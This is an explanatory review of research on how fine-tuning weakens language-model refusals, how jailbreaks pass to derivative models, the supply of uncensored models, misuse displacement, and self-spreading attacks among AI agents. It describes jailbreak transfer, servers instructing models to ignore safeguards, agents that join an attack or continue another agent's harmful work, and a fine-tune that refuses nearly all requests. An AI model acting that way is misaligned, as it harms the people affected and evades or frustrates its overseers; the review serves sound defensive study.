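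A company might take an open-weight chatbot that refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on harmless customer-service records, with no intention of making it less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this kind of training affects refusals. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5, the most harmful grade.

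| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Harmful answers became more common every time, though even in the worst case about two-thirds of answers fell below the most harmful grade. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage. The result therefore depends partly on settings that the base model's developer doesn't control.

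Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning weakens refusals either because the model forgets its refusal training or because the new examples, which all reward helpful answers, upset a balance between helpfulness and caution. Other researchers blamed a few unusual examples that push the weights in ways that undo refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this last explanation by fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted most with refusals, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three did similar damage, so conflict can't be the main cause.

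Guo and colleagues propose that harmful and harmless requests already produce different internal states before refusal training. In their account, the training then connects the harmful states to a refusal, mainly through the last layers, and this connection is narrow. When they measured how much small changes to the weights affect refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the effect on average, compared with 27% for answers to science questions.

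In a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, the internal signal for refusing still grew towards the last layers, but the signal for complying grew larger. In the worst case, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 85.7%. Accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%, so a company that checked only its new model's usefulness might not notice the loss of safety.

Training that leaves refusals intact at first may weaken them later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) theorizes that the first updates barely touch the weights that refusals depend on, but later updates curve towards them. Early in training, the predicted damage grows with at least the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply the damage by sixteen. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples pass filters for harmful content, so screening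 the training data this way won't prevent the damage.

### Safeguards in published fine-tunes

In these experiments, the researchers made the altered models themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivatives that other people had published on Hugging Face, and their results are much less uniform. They gave each derivative five sets of harmful requests and compared its safety score with that of the original chat model in its family. A score of 100 means the model never complied.

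Average safety fell in only two of the four families, by 4.9 points among derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and by 2.3 points among those of Qwen3.5-27B. It rose by 0.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The loss for Llama-3.2-1B is somewhat overstated because Han and Takahashi counted the raw version of that model, which has had no refusal training, as one of the eight fine-tunes. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points.

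Individual models varied far more than the averages. Excluding the raw Llama, changes in the two smaller families ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 18.5. The 18.5-point gain came from a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to call software functions. Its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7 points, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse almost anything.

The sample isn't representative of the models on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi favoured models with good documentation and deliberately included some whose makers had weakened the refusals. The parent models were also less safe to begin with than Llama-2-7b-Chat. The chat version of Llama-3.2-1B scored only 55.8 for safety, meaning it complied with about 44% of the harmful requests, averaged over the five sets. The three AI judges that graded the answers all agreed on just 22.4% of them, so a difference of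 two or three points could easily be noise.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) tested fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model and found that they could preserve, reduce or improve safety. Of the base models it examined, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average.

Training a model to reason step by step may carry more risk. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two small reasoning models gave unsafe answers 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 6% to 22% for ordinary Qwen and Llama chat models. But the paper did not compare each reasoning model with the model it was trained from, so the reasoning models may have started with weaker safeguards.

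Fine-tuning makes safeguards unreliable, though it doesn't always destroy them. A safety team that tests only the base model therefore can't tell how well a derivative refuses harmful requests.

### Flaws that pass down

A weakness found in a base model often exists in its fine-tunes too. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made five fine-tunes of each of eight chat models, using general instructions, programming tasks or mathematics problems. They searched for jailbreaks on each original with a standard automated method, then tried them on its fine-tunes.

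Between 9% and 40% of the attempts worked on both the original and the fine-tune, depending on the original. These figures understate inheritance because the total includes attempts that failed on the original. A more useful comparison is with the same method aimed directly at the fine-tunes, which succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Jailbreaks developed on the original therefore worked between a third and just over half as often as those developed on the fine-tune itself.

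Jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues designed to transfer worked on 63% to 89% of attempts. In a further test on one fine-tune of each original, compressing the model to a lower precision changed success rates little, so repackaged copies probably keep most of these flaws. Additional training on human preferences reduced success somewhat, to between 54% and 76%. In four of the families, adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the average success rate from 67–89% to 52–75%, which suggests that ordinary safety training during fine-tuning leaves most inherited flaws in place.

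Some of these weaknesses may not be inherited, since chat models in general seem to share some flaws. The specially designed jailbreaks often worked on fine-tunes of other base models, in many cases more than 60% of the time. Success rates were usually highest within a family, however, so descent does matter.

Similarity between models may explain both patterns. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure similarity, they gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how often two models represented the same prompts as similar to each other. They also measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another.

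The prediction was never poor for highly similar models. But some dissimilar pairs shared many weaknesses, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee that a jailbreak won't transfer. Angell and colleagues also trained some models on another model's answers to harmless prompts. This made the models more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them, which is evidence that similarity is a cause of transfer.

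All 20 models were developers' own releases, with no community fine-tunes among them. The result probably still applies to community fine-tunes, since a light fine-tune should resemble its parent more closely than two separate releases resemble each other. For open-weight models, a safety team could check the resemblance with harmless prompts before deciding whether a parent's test results are likely to hold for a derivative.

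### One patch for many derivatives

If a derivative's internal states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a patch may only need to strengthen the connection between that distinction and refusal. Han and Takahashi built a patch that works roughly this way. It requires no training, and anyone running a fine-tune can add or remove it.

They first ran the chat model at the head of a family on about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal state at the end of each prompt. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful one gave a direction, v, for each layer, which they scaled to length one. For a small model, this took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor. They then changed certain weight matrices W in each layer by

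ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

The term vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output that lies along v. The patch multiplies that part by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. Han and Takahashi set λ to 0.2 for the two smaller families and 0.4 for the two larger ones, so they strengthened the safety direction by 20% or 40%. They could add the same ΔW to every fine-tune in a family because their weight matrices have the same shape.

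The table shows average changes in points on a scale of 0 to 100. A positive number is always an improvement, so a negative number under "harmless requests" means the models refused more of them.

| Family | Effect of fine-tuning on safety | Effect of patch on safety | On hacking requests | On harmless requests | On general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −4.9 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
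| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.7 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −2.3 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

On average, the patch improved safety in every family and left the fine-tunes safer than the original chat model. The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests, and in the largest family this increase was greater than the gain in safety. Despite the average improvement, three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives got worse overall.

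Some of the extra refusals of harmless requests seem avoidable. Han and Takahashi rebuilt the patch for two problem models using everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, and both then refused fewer harmless requests than they had without any patch. But one model's safety gain fell from 4.6 points to 1.6. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a larger set of weight changes, matched the patch's overall improvement on the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives. It raised safety by less (5.9 points) but slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests.

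These results are good evidence that one patch can be reused across a family, but weaker evidence about how much protection it gives. The prompts for building and testing the patch came from the same collections, and nobody tried to find new jailbreaks against the patched models. Some of the safety gains could become losses if graded by a single AI judge instead of a majority of three. The patch is also useful to people who want to weaken refusals, so Han and Takahashi favour releasing it in stages.

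The alternative is to retrain each derivative. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could restore refusals. Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. About 20% to 22% of answers still received the most harmful grade, compared with 31.8% without the safety examples and 5.5% before fine-tuning.

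### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a small adapter, or with a method that avoids highly sensitive regions of the weights, reduced the early loss of refusals, but the benefit faded as the amount of training data grew. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a kind of forgetting and adapts techniques that help models learn new tasks without losing old ones. All of these methods rely on the person doing the fine-tuning to use them, and that person may not know or care that refusals are at risk.

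In model immunization, the base model's developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated training fails. The method is unrelated to the targeted immunization of a network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four such methods, mainly on image generators and image classifiers, to see what happens when the real fine-tuning differs from the simulated one.

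One method was supposed to stop an image generator from learning to imitate several painters. When the real training matched the training the method had simulated, the protected model's images resembled the painters' work 21% less than an unprotected model's did. Rewording the training prompts cut this reduction to 8%. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the protected model imitated the painters about 5% better than the unprotected one. Preparing another method for five different prompts didn't solve the problem either.

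The developer of an open-weight model can't predict which data and settings thousands of people will choose. Li and colleagues studied deliberate misuse, but well-meaning users also vary their data and settings, so a safeguard that works only under expected conditions would probably be unreliable for them too.

Filtering the pretraining data is more promising because it doesn't depend on refusals surviving further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

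If filtering the training data keeps some knowledge out of a base model, its derivatives should lack that knowledge too, unless someone adds it back. This makes filtering the strongest case for working on base models. But filtering can't repair a model that is already in use, and it is harder to apply to hacking.

### Flagged models that stay in use

Even a patch that works on every derivative helps only if people apply it. The best evidence on whether they do concerns security flaws, not failures to refuse harmful requests. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Most of the flagged problems involve file security, such as a model file that can run hidden code when someone loads it. The database also covers backdoors and unsafe operations while a model runs.

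Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) were still referenced in public code on GitHub, in 5,040 projects. Some of those references are harmless, such as those to the most frequently referenced model, which Hugging Face made for automated tests. Some of the code may predate the warnings, and without a comparison with unflagged models it is impossible to tell whether the warnings reduced use. They clearly didn't end it, though, and none of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of a model's origin or safety.

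Only 136 of the flagged models had known derivatives. Of the 419 derivatives in all, 43 were also flagged. The number of unsafe derivatives may be higher because many models have never been scanned. One flagged text classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, had 24 fine-tunes. Just four had moved to a safer file format, and most of the 24 had not been scanned.

Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Most of these file flaws therefore seem to arise in the derivative, or at least aren't visible in the parent, so scanning only base models would miss them. A jailbreak exploits a model's learned behaviour, which fine-tuning mostly preserves, while a file flaw can appear whenever someone saves a model in an unsafe format.

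The slow uptake is also discouraging for behavioural patches. Moving to a safer file format doesn't make a model less useful, whereas Han and Takahashi's patch makes it refuse more harmless requests. The patch would probably spread fastest through the cloud companies that serve open-weight models.

### Testing base models or training them

If flaws pass down more reliably than safeguards, a safety team gets more from testing a base model than from safety-training it alone. Suppose testers find 20 jailbreaks in a base model with 500 fine-tunes, and each jailbreak has a 30% chance of working on any one fine-tune. The average fine-tune is then vulnerable to six known jailbreaks before anyone has tested it separately. Confirming which ones work could take little effort if the attacks are automated and reusable.

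Testing a base model can give early warning that its derivatives are unsafe, but it can't show that they are safe. Even if the base model passes every test, a fine-tuned version may fail because it has lost refusals that the base model had.

Finding flaws also doesn't protect anyone until somebody acts on the results. If the developer only retrains the base model, existing fine-tunes keep their old weights, and future ones may lose the new refusals. The tests are more valuable if the team shares them with the makers of derivatives, along with a patch that works across the model family. Companies that host the derivatives could also use the results to improve their filters, which don't depend on the models' own refusals.

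The evidence for the asymmetry is suggestive at best. Safeguards clearly survive unevenly, and many flaws do pass down, but none of these studies measured both on the same derivatives. The published models in Han and Takahashi's study kept much of their parents' safety on average, while Tan and colleagues' standard jailbreaks failed on fine-tunes more often than they worked. Lost safeguards and inherited flaws are also hard to separate. If a fine-tune stops refusing altogether, every jailbreak that worked on its parent will appear to work on it too, although it would have complied without one.

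An experiment on whole lineages could settle the matter. Researchers could take ten root models from different developers and pick 30 published derivatives of each at random, including merges and compressed copies. For each derivative, they would measure two shares:

- R, the share of harmful requests refused by the root that the derivative also refuses
- J, the share of jailbreaks effective on the root that also work on the derivative, counting only requests that the derivative refuses when someone asks directly

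To see how much of J comes from sharing a base model, researchers would try the same jailbreaks on unrelated models of similar size and ability. Where the training data are public, they could also patch the base model, repeat the original fine-tuning and check whether the patch survives.

A low R and a high J would confirm the asymmetry and favour testing roots while repairing derivatives directly. If both were high, safety-training the root would protect most of its derivatives, and testing it would reveal most of the remaining flaws. If J were low, even thorough tests of a root would reveal little about its derivatives, so a safety team would have to test the important ones individually.

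## Whether misusers switch to unprotected models

Even if a safeguard survived in every derivative of a base model, people planning harm could switch to a less protected model, which could cancel the benefit. If switching is easy, safety work on popular models moves deliberate harm to other models without reducing it. Accidental harm doesn't move this way, because the people it affects weren't looking for it.

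### Partial displacement

Some misusers switch and others give up, and those who switch may end up with a worse tool. Suppose a new safeguard stops people who would together have done harm H with a model. If a share d of them switch, and each then does r times as much harm as they would have done with the original, the safeguard prevents

H(1 − d × r).

For example, 100 misusers might each have done $1,000 of damage. If 60 of them switch to a model that lets them do half as much damage, the safeguard prevents $70,000 of damage instead of $100,000. It prevents nothing if everyone switches and the substitute is just as good. The value of r can exceed 1 if the substitute runs on a private computer, where no provider can ban the misuser.

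If the same actors use several models, switching is at least possible. To estimate d, researchers would need to check whether misuse of other models rises soon after one provider tightens its safeguards. To estimate r, they would need to test the substitutes on the tasks that misusers care about.

### The supply of models without safeguards

Misusers have plenty of models to switch to. The security company 10a Labs counted them in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and added everything from 15 prolific publishers. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 classed 3,471 as original models whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusals, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as merges and 178 as datasets. The other 30%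 were false hits. GPT-5 judged each candidate once and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the exact totals are uncertain.

A year earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 models without safeguards. They started with 17,104 candidates and mapped how these were related to one another and to the datasets their makers had used. They then trained a classifier to infer from these relationships whether a model had safeguards, which helps when the model's own description is uninformative.

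The second total is more than three times 3,471 mainly because it includes repackaged copies. On the same basis, the two counts are close:

| | Lin and colleagues | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Compressed or repackaged copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| All other models | 2,951 | 4,018 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

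The two counts are similar partly by coincidence, since they cover different periods and use different definitions. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with about 20 million downloads. 10a Labs counted only models whose makers had removed safeguards on purpose. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched mainly by keyword and found 8,608 repositories, so all three counts are in the thousands.

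10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to one of these models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Lin and colleagues found a much lower share, 14 of 229 applications (6%), after two security professionals reviewed each one. They searched GitHub only for model names, whereas 10a Labs also searched for types of application, which may have turned up more malicious ones. Neither percentage measures how many people use the applications to do harm.

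### Actors who used several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of banned actors who seemed to be using more than one model, but doesn't give a count. Some of these actors were combining models rather than switching between them. For example, a Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that it apparently meant to give to a separate video model. Because the two models did different jobs, blocking one would have disrupted the work rather than moved it to the other.

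A stronger case involves an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. OpenAI linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI presented this as an example of how actors can "hop between models", while Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took it as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools. The order of the discoveries is consistent with the actor switching to Anthropic's model after OpenAI's ban, but the actor may have been using Anthropic's model before then.

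The clearest example comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also claimed that colleagues were trying open-weight models on their own machines, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

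Nothing in the case proves that another model wrote the plan. One of the user's reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province, so people could have written the plan. The campaign also achieved little. None of the videos that OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views by late November. The refusal may have made the campaign worse, or the campaign may have been poor anyway.

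OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user came back. A misuser who switches completely disappears from the first provider's records, so threat reports will tend to miss the cases that matter most. They also miss people who give up after a refusal.

Some misusers keep using a model after it refuses their requests. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked it for pieces of code that each looked harmless, probably to assemble them elsewhere. Better refusals wouldn't have helped much here, but monitoring the account's requests over time could, and OpenAI tries to catch such users this way.

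Nobody seems to have measured misuse of other models before and after a provider tightened its safeguards. Trends in supply are a poor substitute, because supply would probably have grown even if no hosted model had become stricter. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, producers released about 89 original models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, but the rise began when automation made such models easier to produce. New applications went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and that growth sped up as Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, made the models easier to install.

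### What misusers lose by switching

Models without safeguards comply with far more unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 such models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues found a somewhat smaller difference (69% against 23%) using other models and prompts.

In Sokhansanj's tests, models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion, but their answers weren't necessarily as useful. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the models and copies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run at home. Someone who wants hundreds of short propaganda comments would lose little by using one of these, but someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software would lose much more, since even the best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the leading hosted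 ones.

Some misusers prefer protected models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons criticising American technology policy. They had to use VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from China, and they did so even though capable Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. Google reported in February 2026 that some underground services advertise their own models but actually rely on jailbroken commercial ones. Of the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues traced to models without safeguards, 71% also offered closed models or models with safeguards.

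These choices suggest that r is below 1 for at least some tasks, although habit and convenience could also explain them. They also show a weakness in protecting only one model at a time. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced basic malware with an unprotected model and then improved it with a more capable protected one. A misuser who splits work this way needs the stronger model only for steps that may look legitimate.

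Displacement matters most when a good substitute exists. In the earlier invented example, a week's work prevented 1,000 harmful answers a month from a large model or 200 from a small derivative. If d × r is 0.8 for the large model, the work on it also prevents only 200. But the derivative's users can switch too, and more easily, because thousands of similar models are available. Displacement is therefore a reason to work on models that are well ahead of any unprotected alternative, not on obscure models in general, which supports protecting the most dangerous models first.

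### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer. Many measures against crime, such as better locks or lighting, make a particular offence harder in a particular place, and critics have often objected that offenders will go somewhere else. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. It found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations, and the opposite, a diffusion of benefit, in 27%. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* defines diffusion of benefit as a fall in crime at nearby places and times that the measure didn't target.

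The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of crime that moved. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved. The objection that offenders always move is therefore wrong for this kind of crime.

AI misuse probably moves more easily than burglary, because a chatbot user can find another model with a search and a download, while a burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to travel and learn new streets. Displaced AI misuse also has no obvious equivalent of a "nearby" place where researchers could look for it.

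Still, one AI company's safety work could help others if they share what they know. OpenAI gave industry partners technical details of several banned operations, which could help another company recognise the same people. Someone who asks a harmful question on impulse may also lose interest after a refusal, but an organised group with a budget and a deadline has strong reasons to keep trying.

If organised groups do most of the harm, counting how many people switch would be misleading. Suppose a safeguard stops 900 casual misusers and 100 organised ones, and each organised misuser does 50 times as much harm as a casual one. If a tenth of the casual misusers and all of the organised ones switch to an equally good model, the 19% of people who switch account for 86% of the harm. The formula above needs separate values of d and r for each group here.

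### Models on exposed servers

Misusers may not need their own hardware, because some Ollama users leave their servers open to the internet, often by accident. Ollama has no built-in password protection. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for these servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 different addresses over the year and about 13,000 on an average day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer.

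SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. A stable core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the servers advertised models that could use software tools, so a stranger might be able to do more with them than generate text.

These figures measure the opportunity for misuse, but not how much misuse occurs. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore safeguards, or about 0.1% of the total. The true number is higher, since many servers don't reveal their instructions. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data has only 135 million parameters, too few to help much with difficult tasks. Scans also can't find servers that their owners have properly closed off, presumably including those of careful criminals.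 As WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, most evidence about private use is anecdotal.

### Platforms and redistributors

This suggests a fourth option for a safety team, which is to focus on the platforms that host models and the redistributors that repackage them, rather than on individual models.

Many people produce models without safeguards, but a few redistributors do most of the repackaging. In 10a Labs' data, at least 1,055 producers made the original models, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 redistributors made repackaged copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. A team that persuaded those three to screen the models they repackage would affect more than half of the copies. To reach the same models at their source, it would have to deal with hundreds of producers. Downloads are also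 concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of publishers account for more than 60% of downloads.

Platforms also influence which models people choose. One family of models without safeguards powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because Ollama's library offers it by default. Leaving such models out of default lists would make them harder to find without banning them. Services that run models for customers can apparently avoid offering them almost entirely. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models lacked safeguards in this way, though low demand might partly explain this.

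Cloud companies could similarly warn customers about exposed servers or change the settings that leave those servers open. In Xu and colleagues' data, ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 46.69% of observations, counting each address once for every day it was visible. Relying on server owners seems far less promising. Xu and colleagues followed servers whose software was too old to include fixes for five known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded at the same address by the end of the year.

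The 46.69% figure is only a rough guide to how much cloud companies could do. SentinelLABS counted every server equally and, by one classification, placed 56% of them on telecom networks, which include home connections and are outside cloud companies' control.

The main objection to the fourth option is that copies persist. The second-largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but downstream copies remain available. If the three largest redistributors vanished with everything they had made, 3,959 repackaged copies would still be left, more than one for each original. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. ModelScope, a Chinese platform, had 1,670 of them, although Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to such models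 there.

Like misuse, redistribution can shift elsewhere. Much of the repackaging is automated, so if the three largest redistributors refused certain models, some of the other thousand could take over the work. The three dominate because they have built efficient systems, and there is no evidence in the data that others couldn't do the same.

Closing redistributors' accounts would also harm some legitimate users. One of the three largest redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as copies of models without safeguards. Closing that account would remove a large number of ordinary models that people run on their own computers. Businesses rely on the same redistributors. One company paid for a model without safeguards to offer to its customers, and 73 repackaged versions of it then appeared on Hugging Face. Models without safeguards also have lawful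 uses, such as fiction for adults and security testing.

Screening models before they are repackaged looks better than removing them afterwards, because it acts before the copies multiply and can be done without affecting a redistributor's other models. Hugging Face relies mostly on users to report problems, and Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the models they identified carried the site's warning label. A safety team could help build an automatic check that labels such models on upload and alerts redistributors. Redistributors could also convert and deliver repaired versions of ordinary models, which would be useful even if screening did little to stop misuse.

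These measures would mostly deter casual misusers, since an organised group needs to find only one surviving copy. Researchers can test how much the measures achieve because the second-largest redistributor has disappeared. They could count how many copies of the same models other accounts published in the months before and after, and check whether new applications built on those models became less common. If other accounts quickly replaced the missing copies, targeting redistributors would achieve much less than their 52% share implies.

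## Whether harm spreads between AI systems as disease does

Targeted immunization assumes that harm itself passes from one AI system to another, unlike displacement, in which people move between models. Harm could pass when a model is derived from a base model, when running agents send each other messages, or when a model is trained on another model's outputs. Only messages between agents resemble an infection closely enough for targeted immunization to apply directly. Systems that use the same model can also fail together without passing anything to one another, in which case protecting a few of them does nothing for the rest.

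### Descent from a base model

Flaws pass from a base model to its fine-tunes but not back, so a repaired base model stays repaired until someone finds a new flaw. In the SIS epidemic model, by contrast, neighbours can reinfect a hub after it recovers.

Suppose a root model has four fine-tunes, and each of these has four of its own, making 21 models in all. Suppose also that a flaw passes from parent to child half the time.

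| Where the flaw starts | Links | Descendants | Descendants that inherit the flaw, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The root | 4 | 20 | 4 × ½ + 16 × ¼ = 6 |
| A child of the root | 5 | 4 | 4 × ½ = 2 |
| A grandchild | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each child has a parent as well as four fine-tunes, so it has one more link than the root. A team that ranked models by number of links would therefore protect the four children first, even though a flaw in the root reaches three times as many descendants as a flaw in one child. Within a family, it is better to rank models by number of descendants.

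The epidemic threshold doesn't apply either. If the chance of inheritance falls from 50% to 25%, a flaw in the root reaches two descendants on average instead of six, and the average falls to zero only if inheritance stops altogether. A flaw could keep spreading through endless generations if each affected model had more than one affected child on average, but most real model families have too few generations for that.

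Protecting root models first still makes sense where safeguards survive fine-tuning and the repair comes before people make the derivatives. But it doesn't produce herd immunity, because repairing three of a root's four derivatives leaves the fourth as exposed as before.

### Messages between agents

Agents read messages, files and web pages, and they write text that other agents read. If a text gets an agent both to follow it and to pass it on, the contagion is literal. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a simple condition for an outbreak:

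R = k × p,

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader follows it and passes it on. The text spreads if R is above 1. On a forum that shows every post to every agent, even the most resistant model in the paper's tests exceeds that level once there are more than ten agents. A tenfold cut in p achieves nothing if each message also reaches ten times as many readers.

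In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how well self-spreading ideas pass between AI agents. They used an automated search to find contagious versions, then tested them in teams of six coding agents and in long chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. In one set of chain tests, agents that had copied the idea into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary file. At a rate of 55%, an idea can keep spreading if each agent meets about two others.

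Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In the coding teams, ideas also spread less when they had to go through an intermediary. Resistance varied between models, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain tests, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

An attack can spread between agents that don't exchange messages directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants whose only contact was through files that their users shared. In its larger simulations, an attack that began with one file reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight.

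There is less evidence of spread outside experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no very successful spread. The clearest observed case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's August investigation, cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents may have copied one another, but common inputs or independent discovery could also explain how they found the board.

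Wu, Ying and colleagues also tested how readily an agent continues another's misconduct. In 20 scenarios, agents from four model setups did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when they took over harmful work already in progress. An agent that rarely starts harmful work may therefore still continue it, as contagion requires.

### Which agents to protect

An agent's position in the network matters about as much as the theory predicts. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour came from four language models. Pastor-Satorras, a coauthor, also worked on the original immunization results. Pairs of agents tried to agree on a word, and once the population had settled on one, some agents persistently used another. The table shows the median share of these agents needed for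 a 50% chance of overturning the convention.

| Position of the stubborn agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The averages on the uneven network were less dramatic (9%, 21% and 37%) because some conventions were much harder to overturn than others, but the order was the same in every condition.

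Much smaller groups show a similar pattern. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), attacks on groups of six agents succeeded 65% of the time from the centre of a star-shaped network, 24% from its edge, and 33% when all six could talk to one another. Uneven networks can also help mistakes spread. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), each unsupported claim led to 0.86 more on average when agents formed a ring and 1.21 more when they formed a scale-free network, so only the scale-free network could sustain an outbreak.

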